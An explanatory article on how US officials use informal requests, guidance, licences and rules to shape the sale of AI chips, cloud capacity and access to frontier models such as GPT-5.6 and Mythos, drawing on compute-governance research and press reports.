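# Informal Government Requests to AI Chip and Cloud Providers

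## What is an informal request, and what can a compute provider do with one?

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to release its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), though no law required it to.

That is an informal request: a government communication asking a company to act, or to refrain from acting, which no law obliges the company to obey. It can arrive as a phone call, a meeting, a letter or a remark from a podium. Governments make such requests of the firms that sell AI chips, the firms that rent out computing capacity and the firms that build AI models. When officials use persuasion or an implied threat in place of a formal legal act, Americans call it jawboning, and the habit is a good deal older than AI. (In 1962 President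 Kennedy attacked U.S. Steel in public over a price rise, and the company took the rise back.)

A government request is informal if the company can refuse it without breaking the law, even if it has excellent reasons to think that refusing would be foolish.

The GPT-5.6 case also shows how unclear these arrangements can be, even when both sides admit that they exist. *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it was limiting the release at the government's request and wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But Gold, citing the news site The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that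 the government was approving access "customer by customer". The two accounts differ on whether officials were just told who the customers were or decided which ones got access.

### From a speech to a statute

Governments have many ways to get a company to do something. From the weakest to the strongest, the main ones are these:

| Instrument | What it is | What the law does to a firm that refuses |
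|---|---|---|
| Public exhortation | An official tells an industry in public what it should do | Nothing |
| Private request | An official asks a company directly | Nothing |
| Guidance | An agency publishes how it reads the law, or what it expects | Nothing for ignoring the guidance, though the agency can still enforce the law behind it |
| Voluntary commitment | A company makes the government a promise that no court can enforce as such | Nothing |
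| Conditional deal | The government offers something it controls, such as an export licence, in return for a promise | Nothing, but the firm goes without what was on offer |
| Is-informed letter | The US Commerce Department privately notifies a named company that it needs an export licence for specified dealings | Civil or criminal penalties |
| Regulation | An agency publishes a binding rule for everyone the rule covers | Penalties |
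| Statute | The legislature passes a law | Penalties |

A company may lawfully refuse any request weaker than an is-informed letter, but refusing to comply with the letter is illegal. A company may also decline a conditional deal, but if it accepts, its promise may be written into a licence, and breaking the terms of a licence is an offence.

It's tempting to take a private message for a request and a public announcement for an order. Both guesses can be wrong.

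On 12 June 2026, two weeks before the OpenAI request became public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order reached foreign nationals inside the United States too, Anthropic's own employees among them. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer instead of trying to sort people by nationality, as National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) recounted. (Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, and access began to return on 1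 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.)

Lutnick's letter worked like an is-informed letter. He sent it to one company, Anthropic, did not publish it, and used it to impose a licence requirement. From the outside, the episode looks much like the request to OpenAI. In both cases, officials dealt privately with one developer about its newest models, and most customers ended up without them. But OpenAI could lawfully have refused, whereas Anthropic would have risked prosecution by refusing.

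President Trump's remarks to reporters on 20 November sounded like a ban but were a public exhortation with a threat attached. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he said, and he threatened "a tremendous tax" on those that did. WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* reported that he also said he had not yet told his staff about the idea. Only Congress can impose a tax, as The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) noted.

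Four days earlier, the administration had issued a formal regulation on a related subject. Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026) described it as the latest step to limit China's use of American chips for training AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for certain data centres. The Vanguard USA reported that the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world if they supply significant computing capacity to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill on the same problem, passed the House in January 2026 but then stalled in the Senate, so it had no legal force.

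Even an order signed by the president can be only a request. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked developers of advanced models to submit them for government review 30 days before release. Quartz (2026) noted that the limits on GPT-5.6 went beyond this voluntary framework, so the government asked more of OpenAI in private than it did in the signed order. The private request was also somewhat like a conditional deal, since OpenAI justified its agreement as the strongest path to broader availability within weeks.

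The form of a government request or order also affects who can challenge it in court. A US court can usually review an agency's conduct only after final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences, and a phone call rarely qualifies. US free-speech law offers another route in cases of coercion, where officials threaten a third party with adverse action, openly or by implication, to make it suppress speech.

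### Why the supply chain invites pressure

Compute providers are a convenient target for officials who want to influence AI, because developers need compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, to train and run their models. A training run is the period of computation in which a developer creates or substantially improves a model. Developers train frontier models, those at or near the most capable of their time, in data centres with tens of thousands of these chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of what data-centre operators could do for regulators, adds that with the technology of the time the chips had to be in the same place.

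The supply chain starts with chipmaking machines. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Chip manufacturers buy those machines, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Other companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the chips and sell them but have no such factories of their own. Cloud companies buy the chips in bulk, install them in data centres with power and cooling, and rent them out. The largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) offer every kind of computing, while neoclouds such as CoreWeave specialise in renting out AI chips. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of the chain, need this capacity to train models and then run them for customers.

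A compute provider is a company that supplies compute, by selling chips or by renting out capacity. (Heim and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for firms that make data-centre capacity available.)

Entering any of these stages at the leading edge is so expensive that few firms do. An official can therefore telephone all the important firms and see immediately which ones are ignoring the request. Similarly, the Bank of England could steer British banking by persuasion because it had about five big banks to persuade, while the Federal Reserve faced so many banks that it had to use legal controls. A cloud company also typically serves several AI developers, so one request to it can affect them all, and a developer that loses its supplier has few others to try.

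Officials can also detect hardware, count it and deny people access to it, which Heim and colleagues give as reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them over the internet. But ASML and TSMC are foreign companies subject to their own governments, so Washington usually needs an ally's help to put pressure on the early stages of the supply chain.

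### What a provider can do when asked

A chip seller can refuse a sale, delay a shipment or move one customer behind another in the queue. Reordering the queue probably hurts the seller least, because when chips are scarce another buyer takes them at once, and the customer who waits will have trouble telling a political decision from an ordinary shortage. But the seller mostly loses control once it delivers the chips.

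A cloud company has power over a customer for as long as the customer rents its computing capacity. It can cap that capacity, suspend the account, measure usage, or report the customer to the authorities. Heim and colleagues group such powers into four roles.

As a securer, the cloud company protects the developer's model from theft with guards, locked buildings, network defences and separation between customers' systems. According to the paper, the usual measures are good enough against most opportunistic attackers if the customer does its part, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. An official who asks a provider for better security is therefore making a substantial request.

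As a record keeper, the company keeps information it mostly collects anyway for billing and maintenance, such as who the customer is and how many chips they used for how long. Nobody has to examine the records until a question comes up. A verifier actively checks that customers are who they claim to be (the aim of know-your-customer proposals) and that their computing jobs match what they declared.

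A compute provider acting as an enforcer restricts a customer's access to compute, though not necessarily by closing the account. It could stop one job, reduce the number of chips available, or slow the customer down until somebody has looked into the matter, much as a bank holds up a suspicious payment. Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification because a provider may act on intelligence from law enforcement agencies rather than on anything it has checked itself. An informal request can put a provider in the same position if an official asks it to drop a customer for reasons it can't check.

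Some requests are far easier to grant than others. Providers cut off accounts routinely, and they control the hardware both physically and through software. Cutting off one particular model was, as of 2024, not possible without looking at the customer's code or data. So a cloud company can carry out "stop serving this developer" in an afternoon. To carry out "stop running this model" it would need the customer's cooperation, or it would have to shut the customer out altogether. (This applies to customers that rent raw machines. A cloud company that itself sells access to a finished model knows perfectly well which model it is running.)

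Heim and colleagues envisioned a legal scheme with licences for developers and a process for appeal. They pointed out that providers could already ration or cut off compute. But in 2024 they found no formal rules on when a developer may use compute at a given scale, no formal channels between providers and regulators, and no clear division of authority between government and industry. An official who makes an informal request can use a provider's power to cut off compute without any of these in place.

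### What a provider can see

How much a provider can usefully do depends on what it knows about the customer's work. To work out what providers know, Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
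| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Data on the whole cluster of machines | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Data on each machine | How busy its chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
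| The job itself | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Already hidden |

Billing and machine data reveal a lot about what a customer is running. A frontier training run is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, communicate with each other in regular patterns, and exchange little traffic with the outside world. Researchers who trained software on records from over 3,000 chip-based jobs could tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues concede that this is less impressive than it sounds. Researchers in this line of work had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

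Estimating the size of a run is easier, since the provider can do it from the bill:

*operations available = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × share of peak speed achieved*

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that such a run would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34% of peak speed. That looks high. An H100 has a rated peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the arithmetic common in training, so at 34% of that speed, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and some 38,000 would be enough to reach the threshold. Very few customers rent even the smaller number of chips, and a provider knows who they are.

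But the result is only an upper limit on the size of any training run the customer did with that provider. The customer may have used the same amount of computing for one enormous run, several small ones, or serving a finished model to the public. A customer that wants to hide can also split the work among several providers so that each sees only an unremarkable fraction, as money launderers break a large payment into small ones.

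The provider can't see what the model is for, what data the developer is feeding it, or whether anyone has run safety tests. This limits what an official can sensibly ask about a training run. A provider can limit a customer to a certain number of chips for a certain number of weeks, but it can't enforce a promise about training data and has no good way of judging whether the run will produce something dangerous. A technique called confidential computing might change that by letting a customer prove a chosen fact about a job without revealing anything else, though in 2024 nobody had fully validated it in commercial use. It would also make it harder for a government to obtain customer data through the provider, because the provider would have nothing readable to hand over.

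### When the developer owns the data centre

All of this assumes that one company rents compute from another. But Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and other leading developers have had close financial ties to their suppliers, including OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon.

When the developer and the compute provider are the same firm, the provider knows the code, data and purpose of the training run, but there is no separate provider to check the developer's account. An official who wants a smaller run has to ask the company that wants a big one, and then take its word for what it did. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for false reporting in such arrangements, and in close partnerships, because both sides profit from fast progress. They argue for extra outside scrutiny. Without it, the official can still ask the chip seller to hold back the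 next shipment, which would constrain the developer's next data centre but wouldn't affect a run already under way in its existing one.

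## What have US officials asked of companies that sell AI chips?

The clearest documented request to hold back a shipment went to ASML, which sells chipmaking machines. In late 2023 the Biden administration asked ASML to cancel some deliveries to China, weeks before a Dutch licensing ban on the machines in those deliveries took full effect.

Bloomberg first reported on 1 January 2024 that US officials had asked ASML to immediately stop some scheduled shipments, and that ASML had cancelled them. According to the report, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had first called the Dutch government, which told the US to raise the matter with ASML directly.

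ASML gave a different reason. In a statement the same day, it said the Dutch government had partly revoked its licence to ship two models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. A revocation is binding, unlike a request, so outsiders can't tell how many machines stayed in the Netherlands because Washington asked and how many because of the revocation. They also can't tell whether the Dutch government would have revoked any part of the licence without Sullivan's call.

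Governments usually announce an export ban before it takes effect, and customers stock up in the meantime. Officials can use a request to prevent this without changing the law.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo publicly warned chip designers that if a company redesigned a chip to fall just under the export limits and still do AI work, she would control the new chip the next day. Nvidia went ahead anyway with the H20, a weakened chip it had designed for the Chinese market to fit under those limits. Raimondo had been sending mixed signals. According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, she also said that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" of that kind. Nvidia followed the published limits and faced no consequences for more than a year.

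### The guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on worldwide chip exports, and issued three guidance documents. BIS did not need a new regulation to publish them, but all three rest on rules that people can go to prison for breaking.

The bluntest request concerns Huawei, whose Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS told companies that Chinese firms had probably developed or produced these chips in violation of US export controls, and that anyone using them risked enforcement action. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists the models as the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

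General Prohibition 10, an existing and binding rule, forbids a long list of acts involving goods under US export jurisdiction when a person knows that somebody has broken the export rules, or is about to, in connection with those goods. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) quotes the list, which includes buying, using, storing, financing and servicing.

The word "knows" matters because, before May 2025, a data-centre owner in the Gulf, for example, could say that it had no idea how Huawei made its chips. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) explained that the BIS guidance put people and companies inside and outside the United States on notice of a likely violation. The guidance created no new offence, but it made the existing one much harder to commit unknowingly.

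Lawyers disagreed about how far the guidance went. Freshfields thought it effectively required a licence for any use of the chips. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) went further, reading BIS as saying that any purchase or use would break the rule. BIS wrote only of chips "likely" made in violation and of use that "risks" a violation. A company could therefore ignore the guidance and argue in court that its chips were made without a violation, but few would want to be the test case. It is hard to say how many firms gave up on Ascend chips for this reason, because a firm that complies just doesn't buy them.

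The second document dealt with Chinese companies that train AI models on rented chips. Miller & Chevalier summarise it as a warning that exports to cloud providers may need a licence if the chips support training for parties headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The warning applied only if the exporter knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It did not cover ordinary commercial training for a Chinese company, and that exclusion became the main dispute eighteen months later.

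In the third document, BIS listed warning signs and suggested checks on customers, such as finding out whether a data centre had the infrastructure to run servers drawing more than 10 megawatts. The wording was mild. BIS "encourages" exporters to consider asking for extra information and assurances, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But Akin adds that a customer's unwillingness to answer may itself count as a warning sign. WilmerHale reports that a senior BIS official had recently told a panel that the agency planned larger penalties where exporters missed warning signs or did too little checking. An exporter who knew about both would probably feel obliged to follow the suggestions.

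BIS used guidance again on 31 May 2026. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule a year earlier, it had left exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS (2026) said that they did, and that the requirement had applied since November 2023. Nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

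BIS was lenient about chips already installed, letting "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using them "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. Operators therefore have a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the agency, whatever it asks for next.

### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, a requirement the government had imposed by is-informed letter. In July the Trump administration reversed course as part of a trade truce with China and signalled that it might allow the sales, according to Fortune (2025).

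In August President Trump told reporters that, in return for allowing H20 sales to China, he had asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, for 20% of the revenue, and that Huang had negotiated the share down to 15%. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, was to pay the same share on its own China chip. Inc. Russia, citing Bloomberg, reported the 15% as an administration plan for the federal budget. It also reported that Beijing was already advising Chinese companies to avoid the H20, which threatened the revenue Washington hoped to share.

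This was an unusually vague conditional deal. Nvidia told investors at the end of August that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15% or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia therefore did not know whether it owed billions of dollars to the same government that decided on its licences.

The legal objections came quickly, and there are two main ones.

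The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. The Supreme Court has enforced this strictly, and in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbour charge on exporters because the charge rose with the value of the cargo, so it was not a fair price for using the port. A charge set as a percentage of revenue has the same flaw. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its licensing powers, also forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

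The stronger defence of the deal is that TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a chip shipped from there to China has arguably never been exported from any American state. A defender could also argue that the payment was a bargain and not a tax because Nvidia agreed to it, but this is weak if Nvidia had to agree to get the licence.

In December 2025 Trump announced a similar arrangement for the H200, a much stronger chip, and this time the government's share was 25%. The formal rule followed in January. In BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency moved these licences from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions were demanding:

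- A laboratory independent of Chinese control must test the chips, and must do it in the United States.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer must have procedures to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

Pillsbury set out these terms and noted that the laboratory may test a sample of each batch instead of every chip.

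The testing condition also let the government collect its 25% share as an import duty, which the Constitution allows, instead of relying on a private understanding. Testing brings the chips into the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and in January Trump imposed a 25% tariff on advanced chips that enter the country and then leave again. The constitutional objection still has some force, because the duty applies to chips passing through to China but not to chips that stay for American data centres, so it looks much like an export tax. And because the chips now leave from an American state, the government can no longer argue that they are exported only from Taiwan.

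The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China* carried Reuters figures showing that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each. Those orders would be worth about $54 billion, and a quarter of that would be about $13.5 billion. But Nvidia had only 700,000 of the chips in stock, and the Chinese government had not yet said whether it would let them in.

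Officials kept discussing further limits in private after a rule was published. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that officials were considering a cap for each Chinese company, which the published rule did not include. AMD's comparable chips would count towards the cap.

### Nvidia's limit on Chinese rentals

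Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them from data centres in other countries. In the autumn of 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was itself restricting this trade, and had told data-centre customers that Chinese companies could no longer make up most of their business.

According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, Nvidia's sales representatives and regional managers began passing the condition on verbally in the summer, apparently putting nothing in writing. It applied worldwide, but only to new contracts. TechRadar also reported that during the year Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips.

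News outlets worded the limit in three ways:

| Outlet | Reported limit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware and Yeni Şafak, from the Financial Times | At least 51% of services go to non-Chinese customers | Services sold |
| TechRadar, from the Financial Times | At least 51% of revenue comes from outside China | Money |
| Singh, from CNBC | No more than 50% of processors rented to Chinese companies | Chips |

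Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* restates the 51% as a 49% ceiling for Chinese customers. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* gives a ceiling of 50%. The one-point difference hardly matters, because every version means that Chinese customers must not be the majority.

The choice of measure matters more. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips and rents 450 to Chinese companies at $4 an hour and 550 to others at $3. Chinese customers have 45% of the chips but provide 52% of the revenue, so the operator passes if the limit applies to chips but fails if it applies to revenue. The Financial Times' sources described a verbal instruction, so it's quite possible that Nvidia's salespeople worded it differently to different customers.

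Nothing on the public record shows that a US official asked Nvidia to do this. The press accounts attribute the policy to Nvidia. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* reported that the company neither confirmed nor denied the policy when Agence France-Presse asked. Nvidia instead said that US policy had long encouraged every cloud company to build on American infrastructure and win business wherever it could.

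The closest thing to a documented request concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the Commerce and Justice Departments said that Commerce asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month.

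Exporters have to keep such records and produce them for BIS, so Nvidia probably couldn't have refused to hand them over. The departments did not say that anyone asked for the no-sell listing. Nvidia may have expected an investigation and dropped the customer on its own, or an official may have suggested it privately.

The 50% figure is another clue. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble to BIS's November 2026 rule, where BIS wrote that exporters had long needed a licence when a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute)" remote user of a data centre. Nvidia had chosen almost the same threshold months before BIS published this, though BIS wrote of a single company taking more than half the computing power, while Nvidia reportedly counted all Chinese customers together. Perhaps Nvidia's lawyers read the old rule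 and reached the same conclusion, or perhaps BIS had told the company how it read the rule. If BIS had told Nvidia, what looked like a commercial policy was closer to private guidance, but the similar thresholds are only weak evidence that it did.

### The rule on remote access

BIS announced its rule in a release dated 15 November 2026 and put out the text the next day. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) gives the document's length as 132 pages.

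The week before BIS released the rule, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. On the day of the release, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet China's president, Xi Jinping.

The worldwide licence requirement for chips bound for data centres applies if the exporter knows that a centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This includes subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP.

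TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's power:

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits*

An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and 750 of them reach the threshold. That is a small amount of computing power for AI, about a fiftieth of what the 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need. The abandoned Diffusion Rule set a higher limit, allowing shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to one recipient under a licence exception. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because BIS was then counting chips shipped to a buyer and now counts computing power that Chinese companies use.

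Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting work across data centres, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share resources. A data centre can also come under the rule long after its operator bought the chips, if it takes on Chinese customers. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

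A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are, because BIS considers diversion more likely there. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments every month. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, but National Law Review, WilmerHale and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) list only the five countries.

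The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public may comment until 19 January.

All of this is binding, but BIS may not have had the power to impose all of it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to tell companies that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

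BIS also made a request in the binding text, writing that companies that had broken the older 50% requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". BIS had only just published its reading of that requirement, so it was in effect asking companies to report that they had broken a rule that some of them had understood differently.

### Who wrote the rule?

In the press release, BIS (2026) described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff.

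Agencies routinely consult each other about export rules, but they don't normally announce that someone else wrote them. WilmerHale took the sentence as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. Decent evidence supports that reading. The previous week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. ABC News reported that Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

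The sentence shows that the department with the legal power over chip exports may not be the one deciding how to use that power, though it doesn't show that anyone in the Treasury or the White House had been making requests of chip companies. If a Treasury official calls a chip seller with a suggestion, the seller can no longer assume that the Treasury has no say over its licences.

### The suppliers' warning

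Within days of the rule, companies selling Nvidia's chips went further than BIS had. They warned neoclouds that renting any capacity to Chinese companies would end their access to the chips, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip buyers told to rule out Chinese firms as customers*, which relayed a CNBC report citing two people familiar with the matter. The reports attribute the warning to "companies selling" the chips, which may not mean Nvidia itself, and none mentions an official asking for it.

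Three imaginary data centres, each filled with H100s, show how differently the tests work:

| Data centre | Rented to Chinese companies | Nvidia's reported limit | November rule's threshold | Suppliers' reported warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 1,000 (10%) | Allowed | Licence needed | Cut off |
| 1,000 chips | 600 (60%) | Not allowed | Below the threshold | Cut off |
| 1,000 chips | 100 (10%) | Allowed | Below the threshold | Cut off |

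(If a single Chinese company rents the 600 chips in the second case, the older 50% requirement applies, at least as BIS reads it.)

In the third case, the data centre loses its supply even though it does nothing that the rule's threshold forbids. The supplier's caution makes sense, because the rule makes it responsible for knowing about its customer's customers. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight both read the rule to mean that if a foreign data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. National Law Review puts it more mildly, describing the missing information as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. The exporter may also have to worry about a non-Chinese tenant that trains models for a Chinese company. Checking for this at every neocloud is expensive, whereas a ban on Chinese tenants costs the supplier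 little as long as somebody else wants the chips.

It is less clear whether anyone else will buy the chips meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. CNBC's sources said that sellers seemed to be looking for new buyers. A Singapore-based cloud provider had already complained that, under Nvidia's milder limit, it was hard to find enough customers outside America.

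## What have US officials asked about cloud capacity and access to frontier models?

In 2026 the White House began asking American AI developers to limit who could use their finished models. In one case some officials also worried that a developer's other customers would use up computing capacity that the government needed.

### The objection to Anthropic's customer list

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company had no plans to release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

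Anthropic then proposed giving roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. Administration officials told the company they opposed the plan on security grounds, according to *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Some White House officials also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve that many organisations without hampering the government's use of the model.

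The objection is well sourced. The Journal cited several people familiar with the matter, and an administration official separately confirmed it to Bloomberg on 29 April (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*). There is less evidence for the worry about computing power, which the Journal got from one person and Bloomberg only repeated from the Journal. It's also unclear whether anyone gave Anthropic this reason, because the Journal mentions only security in describing what officials told the company.

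Neither report mentions a legal order, so Anthropic could apparently have signed up the 70 organisations anyway. (The Commerce Department's licence requirement for Mythos 5 came in June.)

The officials had some reason to worry about security. According to Lowenkron and Anderson, a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Every additional organisation brings more staff and accounts, which give outsiders more ways to get in. The 70 organisations, though, would presumably have used Mythos much as the original 50 did, to find flaws in their software. Keeping them out made the model harder to steal, but it also left those flaws for somebody else to find.

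### A claim on Anthropic's computers

The officials worried that if more organisations used Mythos, government agencies might have to wait longer for answers or get fewer of them. For example, if Anthropic had set aside a fixed amount of capacity for Mythos and 50 organisations shared it equally, adding 70 more would shrink each share by 58%. In practice, customers don't use equal amounts, and Anthropic doesn't have to divide its capacity equally.

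An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company had a shortage, telling Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking to the government about bringing in more organisations (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*).

This is hard to check from outside. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, was among the advisers who had speculated that Anthropic limited access to Mythos partly because it had less computing power than its competitors. Anthropic had just made deals with Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom for more capacity, much of which would take time to come online. The deals suggest that the company expected to need more compute, but not that it had too little to serve 70 more users of one model. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to deny a shortage, since few customers want a supplier that may run out of capacity.

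But if the officials were right, they were asking a private company to leave capacity unsold so that the government could use it. An agency that needs reliable service would normally contract and pay for a guaranteed amount, and the supplier would work out how many other customers it could take. If an official gets the supplier to turn those customers away instead, the agency gets much the same protection without buying anything extra. In this case, Anthropic would lose the revenue and the 70 organisations would go without the model.

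The Defense Production Act lets the US president require companies to fill certain government orders before others. Trump had not invoked the act as of that July, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

The Journal noted that AI companies can give certain users, such as the government, priority when computing power is scarce. Anthropic could therefore have admitted all 70 organisations and made them wait whenever an agency needed the model. This would have addressed concerns about capacity but not about leaks, which is some reason to think that security was the main objection.

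Government demand was growing too. Some agencies already had Mythos, and the administration was working to give it to more of them, even as the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, fought the company in court. Officials who objected to adding private-sector users were therefore partly preserving capacity for the government.

### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

Two months later the White House made a similar request of OpenAI before the company had released the model at all.

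On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 released first to a limited group of trusted partners, according to an anonymous source cited by Bloomberg. Investor.bg's *Администрацията на Тръмп е поискала от OpenAI да забави пускането* relayed Bloomberg's report in Bulgarian. Altman told employees to cooperate with the administration's suggestions on safety and restrictions even where the company disagreed. The source said he didn't explicitly mention Anthropic, which had switched off its two best models less than two weeks earlier.

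The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was also involved. Raj, citing the news site Axios, reported that Lutnick discussed the model with Altman and sought to ensure that the relevant agencies had tested and approved it before a broader release. Lutnick had signed the order to Anthropic earlier that month, which showed that he could impose a licence requirement in response to a concern about a model.

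Raj calls this the first time the US government tried to limit the rollout of a frontier model before its public release. That depends on what counts as a rollout, because officials had already tried to limit the spread of Mythos in April, though Anthropic wasn't planning a public release.

OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were, while Altman's memo to staff described officials approving access "customer by customer". These accounts could both be true if OpenAI sent officials a list of names and dropped any they objected to. OpenAI would only have shared a list, but officials would still have approved every customer who remained on it. Neither side has said whether officials objected to anyone or, if they did, how OpenAI responded.

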